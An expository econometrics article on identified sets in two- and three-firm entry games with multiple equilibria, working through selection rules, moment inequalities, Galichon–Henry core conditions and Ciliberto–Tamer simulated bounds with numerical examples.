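# Identified sets in games with multiple equilibria, and how to compute them without listing every equilibrium

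## Why one set of payoffs can predict several outcomes

A model's identified set contains all the parameter values that fit its assumptions and the observed data. In a textbook regression the set usually holds a single value, but in games it often holds many, because a game can have more than one equilibrium, and then the payoffs alone do not determine how people play. An economist who sees which firms entered which towns, or which airlines fly which routes, can often infer only a range of possible profits. Predictions based on those profits, such as the effect of a subsidy or a merger, are therefore ranges too.

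The standard example is a market entry game between two firms. It is small enough to solve by hand but still shows the full difficulty.

### The entry game

Two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. Firm i, if it enters, earns

β + Δ · (1 if the rival enters, 0 if not) + εᵢ

Here β is the firm's basic profit, and Δ is the effect of the rival's presence, which is zero or negative because the firms compete. The payoff shock εᵢ reflects something about firm i's prospects in this market, such as a good site, that both firms know and the analyst does not. An action profile lists one action for each player, so (1,0) means that firm 1 enters and firm 2 stays out. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a profile in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own action.

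If the rival stays out, firm i earns β + εᵢ by entering, so it enters when εᵢ is at least −β. If the rival enters, firm i earns β + Δ + εᵢ by entering, so it enters only when εᵢ is at least −β − Δ, which is a higher threshold because Δ is negative. A firm with a shock below −β stays out whatever the rival does, and a firm with a shock above −β − Δ enters whatever the rival does. A firm with a shock between the two thresholds enters only if the rival stays out.

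Suppose β = 0 and Δ = −2 for both firms, and the two shocks are independent draws from the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and has the cumulative distribution function F(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bars are 0 and 2. A shock falls below 0 with probability 0.500, between 0 and 2 with probability 0.381, and above 2 with probability 0.119. With ε₁ on the horizontal axis and ε₂ on the vertical axis, the bars divide the plane into nine rectangles. Because the shocks are independent, the probability of each rectangle is the product of one of these probabilities for ε₁ and one for ε₂.

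| | ε₁ below 0 | ε₁ from 0 to 2 | ε₁ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε₂ above 2 | (0,1): 0.060 | (0,1): 0.045 | (1,1): 0.014 |
| ε₂ from 0 to 2 | (0,1): 0.190 | (1,0) or (0,1): 0.145 | (1,0): 0.045 |
| ε₂ below 0 | (0,0): 0.250 | (1,0): 0.190 | (1,0): 0.060 |

Eight of the rectangles have one equilibrium each, and the central rectangle has two pure equilibria. Suppose both shocks equal 1, so that a lone entrant earns 1 and two entrants lose 1 each. If firm 1 enters, firm 2 does best to stay out, and firm 1 then has no reason to leave. The same argument holds with the firms swapped. There is also an equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability one half, which makes the expected payoff from entry 1 − 2 · ½ = 0, the same as staying out. Randomised play needs its own tools, but the two pure equilibria are enough for one set of payoffs to predict more than one outcome.

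### Selection rules and the missing likelihood

Both firms stay out with probability 0.250 and both enter with probability 0.014, no matter what happens in the central cell. The probabilities of the one-firm profiles do depend on the central cell. The three rectangles where (1,0) is the only equilibrium have a total probability of 0.295, so (1,0) occurs with probability 0.295 if the firms never play it in the central cell and 0.440 if they always do. Any probability between these two is consistent with the same payoffs.

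A selection rule is whatever decides which equilibrium the firms play when there are several. It might be history (one chain was there already), a habit of letting the stronger firm go first, or chance. Formally it is a function π(y | x, ε) that gives the probability of each profile y, given the market's observed characteristics x and the shocks ε. The only restriction is that π puts no weight on profiles that are not equilibria. In the entry game this leaves one thing free, the probability of (1,0) at each point of the central cell. Write s for the average of that probability over the cell, and

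P(1,0) = 0.295 + 0.145 · s.

If the firms choose each equilibrium half the time, then s = ½. The observed choice probabilities (the frequencies of each profile in the data) are then 0.250 for (0,0), 0.014 for (1,1) and 0.368 for each one-firm profile.

Different rules produce those same frequencies. The firms could toss a coin, or the firm with the larger shock could always take the market, which by symmetry is firm 1 in half the cases. The frequencies depend only on the rule's average, so they cannot distinguish the two. Molinari, in the handbook chapter *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), identifies this freedom as the main obstacle to computation. The rule can vary with shocks that the analyst never sees, so it is an unknown function with no natural limit on its complexity.

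Economists call such a model incomplete. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (Li, 2026) gives the current definition, which is that with positive probability the model allows more than one outcome for the same parameters, characteristics and shocks. The term comes from *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003), which brought the entry game into this literature. Tamer separated incomplete models from incoherent ones, which have no well-defined map from shocks to outcomes. The distinction mattered because earlier econometricians had required any sensible model to have a unique outcome. In the entry game, that requirement forces the rival effect to be zero for at least one of the two firms, and the rival effect is usually what the study is about. Other researchers kept the interaction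 and removed the multiplicity by assumption, for instance by modelling only the number of entrants, which in the running example is one with probability 0.736 under every selection rule.

Without such an assumption, the analyst cannot use maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, because it needs a single probability of the observed sample for each parameter value. Suppose ten markets all show (1,0). At β = 0 and Δ = −2, the probability of that sample is 0.295¹⁰ if the rule always favours firm 2 and 0.440¹⁰, about 54 times as large, if it always favours firm 1. Kaido and Zhang (2025) point out in *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* that each parameter value implies many likelihoods, typically infinitely many. The rule may also change from one market to the next, they add, so the analyst cannot assume that the markets are draws from one common distribution.

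One can recover a likelihood by adding a parameter for equilibrium selection. Cooper (2002), in *Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria*, writes the likelihood as a weighted average of an optimistic and a pessimistic branch and estimates the weight together with the payoffs. The payoff estimates are then only as reliable as the assumed form of selection.

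### The identified set

The alternative is to keep every payoff value that is consistent with the data under some selection rule. The idea goes back to Jovanovic's *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (*Econometrica*, 1989). Cooper illustrates it with an example from that paper that has a single unknown.

Two people each decide whether to join an activity. Someone who joins earns λ − μ if the other joins too and −μ if not, while someone who stays away earns 0. The term μ is a common shock, meaning a payoff shock that all players share, and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both staying away is always an equilibrium, and both joining is also an equilibrium when μ is no larger than λ. If they both join with probability q whenever that is an equilibrium, then for λ between 0 and 1 the analyst sees both join in a fraction qλ of periods, and can learn qλ but not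 q or λ separately.

Suppose the fraction of cases in which both people join is 0.3. Then λ = 0.3 fits with q = 1, and λ = 0.6 fits with q = ½. Any λ above 1 also fits, with q = 0.3, because joint participation is then always an equilibrium. But λ = 0.2 does not fit with any q, because joint participation would be an equilibrium too rarely. The identified set is therefore every λ from 0.3 upwards. This set is wide, but every value in it is positive, so each person gains from the other's presence. If the two had never joined, the data would not have ruled out any λ.

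In general, then, the identified set contains all parameter values under which some selection rule reproduces the observed choice probabilities. Let θ stand for the payoff parameters (and any parameters of the shock distribution), and let φ(y | x) be the observed probability of profile y in markets with characteristics x. Then

Θ_I = { θ : there is a selection rule π with φ(y | x) = E_θ[ π(y | x, ε) | x ] for every y and every x },

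where E_θ averages over the shocks. Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021), in *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization*, write the same thing more compactly. Each θ comes with a set of distributions that the model could generate, one for each way of selecting, and θ belongs to Θ_I when the observed distribution is among them.

An incomplete model can still have an identified set with one element. This happens in the running example if the analyst knows that the two firms have the same β and Δ. Both firms stay out with probability F(−β)², which equals 0.250 only at β = 0. Both enter with probability (1 − F(−β − Δ))², which at β = 0 equals 0.014 only at Δ = −2. Neither calculation uses the central cell.

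This changes if the rival effects differ across firms. Suppose β is still 0 for both firms, but Δ₁ = −1.5 and Δ₂ = −2.47, so that competition hurts firm 2 more than firm 1. The probabilities of (0,0) and (1,1) are 0.250 and 0.014, as before. The central cell now has probability 0.134, while (1,0) is the only equilibrium in 0.327 of markets and (0,1) in 0.275. If the firms settle on (0,1) in about 70 per cent of central-cell markets, both one-firm profiles appear with frequency 0.368, and the data are identical to those from the symmetric game. For every Δ₁ from −2.87 to −1.02, some Δ₂ and some rule for selecting the equilibrium produce the same data. The rule always selects firm 1 as the entrant in the central cell when Δ₁ = −2.87, and always firm 2 when Δ₁ = −1.02. The whole interval is due to multiplicity, since an analyst who knew that the firms tossed a coin would infer from the equal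 frequencies that Δ₁ = Δ₂ = −2.

Letting β vary by firm as well makes the model more flexible. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (Koh, 2026) computes the identified set for a similar game with β = 0, Δ = −0.5 and all four firm-specific parameters unknown. On Koh's grid, the effect of competition on firm 1 ranges from −0.910 to −0.055, so the analyst learns that competition hurts firm 1 but very little about how much.

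The set Θ_I as defined here is sharp, meaning it uses everything the model and the data imply, so no value in it could be ruled out. A larger set that contains the sharp one is an outer set. In the example, an analyst who used only the frequencies of (0,0) and (1,1) would get an outer set containing the pair Δ₁ = −0.5, Δ₂ = −3.24. That pair matches both frequencies, but at those values (0,1) is an equilibrium in only 0.311 of markets, and the firms play it in 0.368, so no selection rule can make the pair fit the data. The only error in an outer set is that it includes values that could have been excluded. Kline and colleagues note that people settle for outer sets because a single violated restriction is enough to rule a value out, whereas proving a set sharp means showing that every value left in it could have produced the data. Using the definition directly would mean searching over selection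 rules for each θ, so most of the literature works with inequalities that don't involve the selection rule.

### More data of the same kind do not help

Partial identification means that Θ_I has more than one element, and it is distinct from sampling error. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 markets reduces the standard error of the frequency of (1,0) from about 0.015 to about 0.0015, but the interval for Δ₁ remains −2.87 to −1.02 because it was computed from the true probabilities. Econometricians therefore define identification as if the sample were infinite and treat estimating the probabilities as a separate problem.

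Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, list four unknowns in a prediction from such a model: which equilibrium the players choose, the shocks, the payoff parameters within their identified set, and the sampling error in that set. Knowing the payoff parameters exactly would remove only the last two. In a new market with β = 0 and Δ = −2, the probability that firm 1 enters alone could still be anywhere from 0.295 to 0.440.

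Tamer showed that the identified set for the entry game's parameters shrinks to a point if the data include a variable that shifts one firm's profit, leaves the other's unchanged, and varies widely enough. Where the variable makes firm 2 almost certain to stay out, firm 1 faces an ordinary yes-or-no decision, and its entry rate gives β₁. Where firm 2 is almost certain to enter, firm 1's entry rate gives β₁ + Δ₁. The central cell has almost no probability in either case, so which equilibrium is selected there hardly matters. Few data sets contain a variable that moves one firm's profit that far without affecting its rival's. The same paper also claimed that an estimator exploiting the multiplicity is more efficient than existing ones. Tamer's 2004 *Corrigendum on Incomplete Bivariate Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* withdrew this as a general result because it relied on a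 faulty lemma, but the identification argument is unaffected.

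## Choosing an equilibrium concept and what to assume about selection

Before computing anything, the analyst has to decide what counts as an equilibrium and what to assume about which one the firms play when there are several. Studies of entry usually handle selection in one of four ways. The table applies all four to the same data from the two-firm entry game. Both firms stay out in 0.250 of markets, both enter in 0.014, and each enters alone in 0.368. The analyst knows that β = 0 but not the two rival effects.

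| Assumption | What the data then imply about Δ₁ | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only the number of entrants | −2 if Δ₁ = Δ₂; otherwise anything from −3.53 to 0 | An ordinary likelihood | The number may differ across equilibria, and the firms' identities go unused |
| Impose an order of moves | −2.87 if firm 1 moves first, −1.02 if firm 2 does, −2 if the firm with the larger shock does | A likelihood for each firm's entry | A wrong order distorts the payoffs |
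| Estimate a selection rule | No single value without more data, because the rule is a third unknown and only two frequencies remain to fit | Point estimates and point predictions | The rule may have the wrong form, and the analyst must find every equilibrium |
| Leave selection unrestricted | −2.87 to −1.02 | Conclusions that hold under any rule | A range too wide to settle the question |

### Counting the entrants

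The number of entrants in the entry game is the same under every selection rule, so an analyst who models only that number can use maximum likelihood again. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, did this for five trades, including doctors, dentists and druggists, in 202 isolated American towns. They estimated how many customers a town needs to support one firm, two firms and so on.

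These thresholds measure how competition changes as firms enter. Suppose one firm needs 2,000 customers to break even and four firms need 16,000, or 4,000 each. If fixed costs are the same, a customer yields half as much profit with four firms as under monopoly. Bresnahan and Reiss found that almost all of the change in competition came with the second and third firms. But the thresholds don't measure the level of competition. If four firms kept the monopoly price, each would need only 2,000 customers, and the number per firm would stay constant as firms entered, just as it does once a market is fully competitive.

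The number of entrants is unique only under restrictions on profits. Berry (1992), in *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, proved uniqueness for profits of the form v(N) + φₖ, where v falls with the number of entrants N and φₖ is firm k's own advantage. Let N* be the largest n for which the firm with the nth-largest φ would make a profit among n entrants. If more than N* firms entered, the entrant with the smallest φ would lose money and leave. If fewer entered, at least one of the N* firms with the largest φ would be outside and could enter profitably. Every pure equilibrium therefore has N* entrants, though not always the same ones.

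The proof allows firms to differ in fixed costs but requires every rival to reduce a firm's profit by the same amount. Suppose one large firm and two small ones can enter. The large firm earns 2 alone and loses 1.5 for each small firm that enters. A small firm earns 1 alone, loses 2 if the large firm enters and loses 0.5 if the other small firm does. The large firm alone is an equilibrium, because a small entrant would earn −1. The two small firms together are also an equilibrium, because each earns 0.5 and the large firm would earn −1 by joining them. *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) describes this case and notes that uniqueness also fails when firms benefit from each other's presence. With Δ = +2 in the two-firm game, both entering and both staying out are equilibria whenever both shocks lie between −2 and 0.

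Aguirregabiria and Mira object that the counting approach excludes firms with different production costs or differentiated products, which are often the subject of a study. Even where the count is unique, it can provide little information about individual firms. In the table, it only bounds Δ₁ between −3.53 and 0 unless the analyst also assumes that the two rival effects are equal.

### Imposing an order of moves

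If firm 1 moves first in the central cell, it enters and firm 2 stays out. Assuming an order of moves thus selects one of the two equilibria and predicts who enters. Berry needed such predictions to estimate how much an airline gains from a large presence at an airport. The study covered 1,219 pairs of large American cities in 1980, with up to 26 airlines that might serve each pair.

Berry tried two orders of entry. In one, the most profitable airlines move first, on the grounds that if too many airlines entered, a war of attrition would quickly remove the weakest. In the other, airlines already on the route move first, which is plausible if they influence the airport's management and can get gates before a newcomer. The likelihood is hard to calculate under either order. With 26 candidates and 11 entrants, there are more than seven million possible groups of entrants, so Berry simulated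 the probabilities.

The table shows that putting the wrong firm first changes the estimate of Δ₁ but leaves the fit perfect. Yoon (2020) studies the case in which the players know the order but the analyst does not, and estimates the distribution of orders along with payoffs.

### Estimating the rule

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, estimate from data which kinds of equilibrium the players favour. They score each equilibrium on features such as whether it is in pure strategies, whether it maximises joint profits, and whether another equilibrium would be better for everyone. The probability of playing an equilibrium is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all equilibria of that game.

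Computing that sum still requires finding every equilibrium. With five players and two actions each, this took up to 20 minutes for a single draw of the payoffs. Repeating it at every trial value of the parameters would take too long, so Bajari and colleagues solve a fixed set of simulated games once and reweight them as the parameters change.

They applied the method to bidding for highway paving contracts in California, modelling the entry decisions of the four largest contractors. The estimated coefficient on maximising joint profits was 6.44, which means that an equilibrium that maximises joint profits is roughly 600 times as likely to be selected as one that is otherwise the same. They read this as a sign of tacit collusion. They also concluded that contractors favour mixed equilibria over pure ones, but the evidence for that is weaker, since the 95 per cent interval for the relevant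 coefficient, −2.49 to 0.20, includes zero.

How much an analyst can learn about equilibrium selection from data depends on the game. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 if not. In equilibrium, they both choose the first option, both choose the second, or each pick at random, in which case they mismatch half the time. If they mismatch in 10 per cent of plays, they must be randomising in 20 per cent. But larger games can have more equilibria than observable frequencies, and then the analyst cannot recover the selection rule without further restrictions, even if the payoffs are known exactly. Bajari and colleagues therefore restrict how the rule can depend on payoffs and rely on variables that shift one player's profit but not the others'.

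### Leaving selection open

Ciliberto and Tamer make no assumption about selection, not even that the rule is the same in every market. In 2,742 American airline markets from 2001, they found that the large carriers (American, Delta and United) affect their competitors differently from Southwest and the low-cost carriers. This casts doubt on the assumption that every rival lowers a firm's profit by the same amount, and the evidence comes from the industry Berry studied. Without a selection assumption, however, the analyst gets a set of possible payoffs and needs a workable way to compute it.

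### What each equilibrium concept assumes the players know

Pure Nash equilibrium with complete information assumes that each firm knows its rivals' shocks and correctly anticipates what they will do. This suits markets where firms have watched each other for years, which is why Ciliberto and Tamer interpret their data as a long-run equilibrium.

With private information, each firm sees only its own shock and knows how likely its rival is to enter. At β = 0 and Δ = −2, a firm whose rival enters with probability p will enter if its shock is at least 2p. In the only equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 0.337. Both enter in 11.4% of markets and neither enters in 43.9%, compared with 1.4% and 25.0% under complete information. An analyst who assumes the wrong information structure will therefore misestimate the payoffs, even though the private-information model has a single equilibrium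 here and looks easier to work with. Private information also does not always remove the multiplicity. With β = 3 and Δ = −6, both firms may enter with probability 0.5, or one may enter with probability 0.93 and the other with probability 0.07.

Mixed equilibrium again assumes that firms know each other's payoffs, but each firm knows only the probabilities with which its rivals act. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-firm game with both shocks equal to 1, the firms enter together a quarter of the time, and each loses 1 when they do.

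In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a private recommendation, knows the joint distribution of recommendations, and cannot gain by ignoring its own. With both shocks still at 1, let the recommendations be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1) with probability one third each. A firm told to enter knows that its rival will stay out, so it earns 1. A firm told to stay out believes its rival will enter with probability one half, so it expects 0 from entering and cannot gain by doing so. No mixture of Nash equilibria produces these frequencies, because in the only Nash equilibrium that ever leaves the market empty, both firms enter as often as neither does.

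Kline and Tamer favour correlated equilibrium for predictions partly because it covers every way of selecting among Nash equilibria. Its conditions are also linear, so it is much easier to compute than mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

### When there is no pure equilibrium

Some games have no pure equilibrium. Kline and Tamer give an example with three firms in a circle, where each firm finds entry profitable exactly when the next firm stays out. This happens, for example, if each firm earns 1 from entering, minus 2 if the next firm enters.

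If firm 1 enters, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters, which makes entry unprofitable for firm 1. If firm 1 stays out, firm 3 enters, so firm 2 stays out and firm 1 wants to enter. There is therefore no pure equilibrium. The same is true for any odd number of firms, but with four firms, 1 and 3 can enter while 2 and 4 stay out. The three firms do have a mixed equilibrium, in which each enters with probability one half and expects a profit of 1 − 2 · ½ = 0 from entering.

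The circle arises because firm 2 hurts firm 1 but firm 1 does not hurt firm 2. Kline and Tamer note that a pure equilibrium always exists when profits are linear and the effects are symmetric. In that case, consider the sum of the entrants' stand-alone profits and the effect between each pair of entrants, counting each pair once. When a firm changes its action, this sum changes by exactly as much as the firm's own profit, so no firm can gain by moving away from the profile with the highest sum. Even with two firms, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist if the effects have opposite signs. With Δ₁ = +2 and Δ₂ = −2, firm 1 gains from firm 2's entry while firm 2 loses from firm 1's, and there is no pure equilibrium in 0.145 of markets. The outcome probabilities in a model restricted to pure play then add up to less than one.

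Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, report that an equilibrium is also not guaranteed to exist in games where firms enter and leave over time, unless the firms can randomise.

A counterfactual can have no pure equilibrium even when every market in the data has one. Suppose the basic profit of the three firms is −0.5 instead of 1. No firm enters, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is pure and the data show empty markets. A subsidy of 1.5 per entrant raises the basic profit to 1, where there is no pure equilibrium to predict. A subsidy of 3.5 would raise it to 3, and all three firms would enter. Ciliberto and Tamer never encountered a case with only mixed equilibria when they estimated their airline model, but such cases could still arise under a policy that changes payoffs. Kline and Tamer add that the equilibrium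 concept may also need to change. Firms that reached a Nash equilibrium through long experience may not be in one soon after a new policy, so an analyst could reasonably use Nash equilibrium for the data and a weaker concept for the prediction.

Assuming an order of moves guarantees a prediction here, but it changes the game. If firms 1, 2 and 3 move in that order, firm 1 foresees that its entry would keep firm 3 out, which would lead firm 2 to enter. Firm 1 therefore stays out, as does firm 2, and firm 3 enters. This is not an equilibrium when the firms move simultaneously, because firm 1 would enter if firm 3 were in and firm 2 were out. In the two-firm game, the order of moves only selects between equilibria of the simultaneous game.

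### Whether to restrict selection

The best argument for a selection rule is that answering policy questions requires predictions. Bajari and colleagues argue that an analyst who estimates only payoffs cannot simulate the model. Kline and Tamer's approach weakens that argument, since it yields a range of predictions without a rule, but a range that includes both a gain and a loss may not help someone who has to decide on a subsidy. In some markets the analyst also knows something about how firms coordinate, such as which airline already holds the gates. And if selection depends on payoffs, as Bajari and colleagues assume, a rule estimated from past play can carry over to a new policy.

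The argument against assuming a selection rule is that neither theory nor data usually supports a particular one. Game theory does not determine which option two players will settle on when both options give the same payoffs. Koh observes that assumptions about selection are hard to discipline empirically, and the table shows why, since three different orders of moves fit the same frequencies exactly. If selection depends on history or convention instead of payoffs, there is also little reason to expect the old rule to still hold after the policy.

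The case for restricting equilibrium selection is strongest when the analyst can name a mechanism that operates both in the data and under the policy. Without one, it makes sense to compute the unrestricted identified set first and impose selection rules afterwards. If the other assumptions stay the same, the set under any rule is a subset of the unrestricted set, so the analyst can compare the two to see how much of the precision comes from the rule.

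## Writing the identified set as inequalities, and the cost of enumeration

A parameter value belongs to the identified set if some selection rule makes the model reproduce the observed choice probabilities. Trying every selection rule is impossible, but when a game has finitely many action profiles, we can instead check that each event's observed probability is no greater than the largest probability the model can give it. An event is any set of action profiles, such as "exactly one firm enters", which in the two-firm game is the set {(1,0), (0,1)}.

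### The generalised likelihood of an event

Write G_θ(x, ε) for the set of pure equilibria when the payoff parameters are θ, the market has characteristics x and the shocks are ε. A selection rule that favours an event A as strongly as possible picks a profile in A whenever at least one of them is an equilibrium. Under that rule, A has probability

L_θ(A | x) = P_θ( G_θ(x, ε) contains at least one profile in A | x ).

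Galichon and Henry (2011) call this the generalised likelihood in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria*. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the generalised likelihoods of separate outcomes do not add up. At β = 0 and Δ = −2, (1,0) and (0,1) each have a generalised likelihood of 0.440, but the event that either occurs has 0.736. This is less than their sum because the central cell, where both are equilibria, counts towards each profile but only once towards the pair.

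Their theorem says that θ belongs to the sharp identified set if and only if

φ(A | x) ≤ L_θ(A | x) for every event A and every x,

where φ(A | x) is the total observed probability of the profiles in A. The mathematician Zvi Artstein had proved an equivalent fact about random sets in 1983. Galichon and Henry describe a distribution that satisfies all the inequalities as lying in the "core" of the generalised likelihood, a term from cooperative game theory, where an allocation is in the core if no coalition can improve on it.

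The calculation is short in one of their examples, where two firms benefit from each other's entry and their entry costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both staying out is always an equilibrium. Both entering is also an equilibrium when neither cost exceeds θ, which happens with probability θ². If both firms enter in a fraction p of markets, the only inequality that can fail is p ≤ θ². The identified set for θ therefore runs from √p to 1, and the derivation uses no selection rule.

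The table applies the theorem to the running example, with β = 0 for both firms and two candidate values of Δ.

| Event | Frequency in the data | Generalised likelihood at Δ = −2 | Generalised likelihood at Δ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (1,1) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.143 |
| (1,0) | 0.368 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| (0,1) | 0.368 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| Exactly one firm enters | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.607 |
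| At most one firm enters | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.857 |

At Δ = −0.5, (1,0) is an equilibrium only if ε₁ is at least 0 and ε₂ is below 0.5, which has probability 0.5 · 0.622 = 0.311. The firms play (1,0) in 0.368 of markets, so no selection rule can make Δ = −0.5 fit the data. At Δ = −2, no event in the table occurs more often than the model allows, nor does any event the table omits.

### Why the inequalities are necessary and sufficient

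The inequality φ(A | x) ≤ L_θ(A | x) is necessary because a selection rule puts weight only on equilibria. At every shock, the total weight it gives to the profiles in A is therefore at most 1 if some profile in A is an equilibrium, and 0 if none is. Averaging this bound over the shocks gives the inequality.

Sufficiency is the harder direction, because it requires constructing a selection rule from the inequalities alone. In a finite game, this means moving probability from shocks to outcomes. Fix x, and for each possible set of equilibria u, let q_u be the probability of the shocks at which the equilibria are exactly the profiles in u. Each u is then like a depot that holds q_u of probability, and each profile y is like a shop that needs φ(y | x). Depot u can supply only the profiles in u.

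Suppose that some delivery plan, in which depot u sends m(u, y) to profile y, meets every need exactly. Then the rule that plays y with probability m(u, y)/q_u when the set of equilibria is u picks only equilibria and reproduces the observed probabilities. So θ is in the identified set whenever a complete plan exists. It remains to show that if no complete plan exists, some event violates its inequality.

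Take a plan that delivers as much as possible without giving any profile more than it needs, and suppose some profile y₀ still gets less than it needs. Build an event A, starting with y₀ alone. For each depot that could supply a profile already in A, add to A every profile to which that depot currently delivers. Repeat until A stops growing.

No depot that could supply A has any probability left over. If one did, it could send a little more to a profile in A. The depot whose deliveries brought that profile into A could then divert the same amount to an earlier member of A, and so on back to y₀. Total deliveries would rise, but the plan already delivers as much as possible. By construction, the depots that could supply A deliver only to profiles in A. These profiles therefore receive all the probability of the regions that have an equilibrium in A, which is L_θ(A | x). Since y₀ is short and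 no profile receives more than it needs, this total is less than φ(A | x), so A violates its inequality. If every inequality holds, no profile can be short and a complete plan exists.

At Δ = −2 there are five depots. Four hold probability that can go to only one profile: 0.250 for (0,0), 0.014 for (1,1), and 0.295 for each one-firm profile. The fifth, the central cell, holds 0.145 that can go to either one-firm profile. Each one-firm profile must receive 0.368 in total, which is achieved by sending half of the central cell's probability to each. This plan corresponds to the coin toss, or to any other rule that selects each firm half the time.

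At Δ = −0.5, the regions of the unobservables that can produce one-firm profiles have total probability 0.607, but those profiles have probability 0.736 in the data, so about 0.13 is left unmatched. Competition this weak would also produce far more two-firm markets than the data contain, since the region where both firms enter has probability 0.143 and only 0.014 of markets have two firms. The unmatched probability in the best transport plan always equals the largest violation of the inequalities over all events. Here the largest violation is 0.13, for the event "exactly one firm enters", while the violation for (1,0) alone is 0.06.

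The event containing every profile also has an inequality, which usually holds trivially because both sides equal 1. It fails if some shocks leave the game without a pure equilibrium. With Δ₁ = +2 and Δ₂ = −2, the generalised likelihood of the event containing all four profiles is 0.855, so the theorem excludes those payoffs from the identified set whatever the data. An analyst who thinks firms sometimes randomise needs a different characterisation, because inequalities on events do not in general capture all the restrictions of a model with mixed equilibria.

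### Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds and how to simulate them

In their airline study, Ciliberto and Tamer used two inequalities for each profile:

P(y is the only equilibrium) ≤ φ(y | x) ≤ P(y is an equilibrium).

The upper bound is the event inequality for y alone. The lower bound is the event inequality for all the other profiles together. Those profiles cannot occur more often than at least one of them is an equilibrium, so y must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium. For (1,0) at Δ = −2, the lower bound is 0.295 and the upper bound is 0.440.

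With two firms and logistic shocks, both bounds are products of a few probabilities. With more firms and correlated shocks they rarely have formulas, and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Supplement to "Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets"*, give a procedure for simulating them:

1. Sort the markets into cells with the same characteristics, and estimate φ(y | x) by the frequency of each profile in the cell.
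2. For each market, draw R sets of independent shocks. Keep these draws for the whole analysis, so that the results change only when the parameters do.
3. Pick a trial value of θ, and transform the draws so that they have the variances and correlations that θ specifies.
4. For each draw, calculate every firm's profit under each of the 2ᴷ profiles, where K is the number of potential entrants.
5. Mark each profile from which no firm would gain by changing its own action. These are the pure equilibria at that draw.
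6. If there is one equilibrium, add 1 to its lower count and 1 to its upper count. If there are several, add 1 to the upper count of each and leave the lower counts alone.
7. Divide the counts by R to get the two bounds for each profile.
8. Measure how far the observed frequencies fall outside the bounds, average over markets, and repeat from step 3 with another θ.

Suppose the trial values are β = 0 and Δ = −2 and one draw is (1, 1). Both one-firm profiles are equilibria, so we add 1 to the upper count of each. If the next draw is (3, 1), firm 1 enters whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 then stays out. Only (1, 0) is an equilibrium, so we add 1 to both its upper and lower counts.

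The distance in step 8 is the Euclidean norm of the shortfalls below the lower bounds plus the Euclidean norm of the excesses above the upper bounds. It is zero exactly when every profile's probability lies within its bounds. At Δ = −0.5, the probability of (1,1) is 0.128 below its lower bound and the probability of each one-firm profile is 0.057 above its upper bound, so the distance is 0.128 + √2 · 0.057, or about 0.21. At Δ = −2, the distance is zero.

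Simulation makes this distance noisy. A probability of 0.25 estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.04, and an error in either direction can look like a violation, so a parameter value that satisfies every bound will often have a positive estimated distance. Ciliberto and Tamer's proofs remove the problem by letting the number of draws grow faster than the square of the number of markets. This condition doesn't determine how many draws a particular sample needs, but the square of their 2,742 markets is about 7.5 million, and they used 20 and 100 draws per market. The results with 20 and 100 draws were essentially the same, but in both cases the search sometimes found two minima, one of them economically odd, for example because it implied that a firm's entry raised its rivals' profits. With 5,000 draws, the odd minimum was no longer a minimum. Anyone repeating the exercise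 should therefore check the final answer with many more draws than the search uses.

The researcher must also decide how to treat draws that have no pure equilibrium. Ciliberto and Tamer leave them out of both bounds, whereas the event inequalities would rule out the parameter value. The choice did not affect their airline results, but it could matter in an application where competitive effects have opposite signs.

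### When the two bounds per profile are sharp

In the two-firm game, the bounds give the identified set exactly. When competition hurts both firms, (0,0) and (1,1) are each the only equilibrium wherever they are equilibria, so their lower and upper bounds coincide and the data must match them exactly. The bounds on (1,0) then require its frequency to equal 0.295 + 0.145 · s for some s between 0 and 1. Playing (1,0) with probability s throughout the central cell reproduces this frequency and, because the four frequencies add up to one, that of (0,1) as well. If the firms benefit from each other, the same argument works with (0,0) and (1,1) as the profiles that share a region.

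The argument works because there is only one unknown number, s. With three firms there are several regions with multiple equilibria, and the bounds allow each profile to be selected more often without the others being selected less often. Ciliberto and Tamer acknowledge in a footnote that they do not use the fact that selection probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose three firms each earn 2 + ε from entering alone and lose 2 for each rival that enters. A firm is willing to enter alone if its shock ε is at least −2, with one rival if it is at least 0, and with two if it is at least 2. With standard logistic shocks, the profile in which only firm 1 enters is an equilibrium with probability 0.881 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.220 and the only equilibrium with probability 0.130. By symmetry, these bounds also apply to the other one-entrant profiles and the three two-entrant profiles.

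Suppose that each one-firm profile occurs in 0.200 of markets and each two-firm profile in 0.132, while the market is empty or full in 0.002 of markets each, as the model predicts. Every profile lies within its bounds, so Ciliberto and Tamer's distance is zero. But all rivals have the same effect in this game, so the number of entrants is the same under every selection rule. The model therefore predicts that exactly one firm enters with probability 0.498, while in the data this happens with frequency 0.600. No selection rule can produce these frequencies, and the inequality for the event "exactly one firm enters" rules out the payoffs. The two-sided bounds on all eight profiles together allow that frequency to be anywhere from 0.391 to 0.605.

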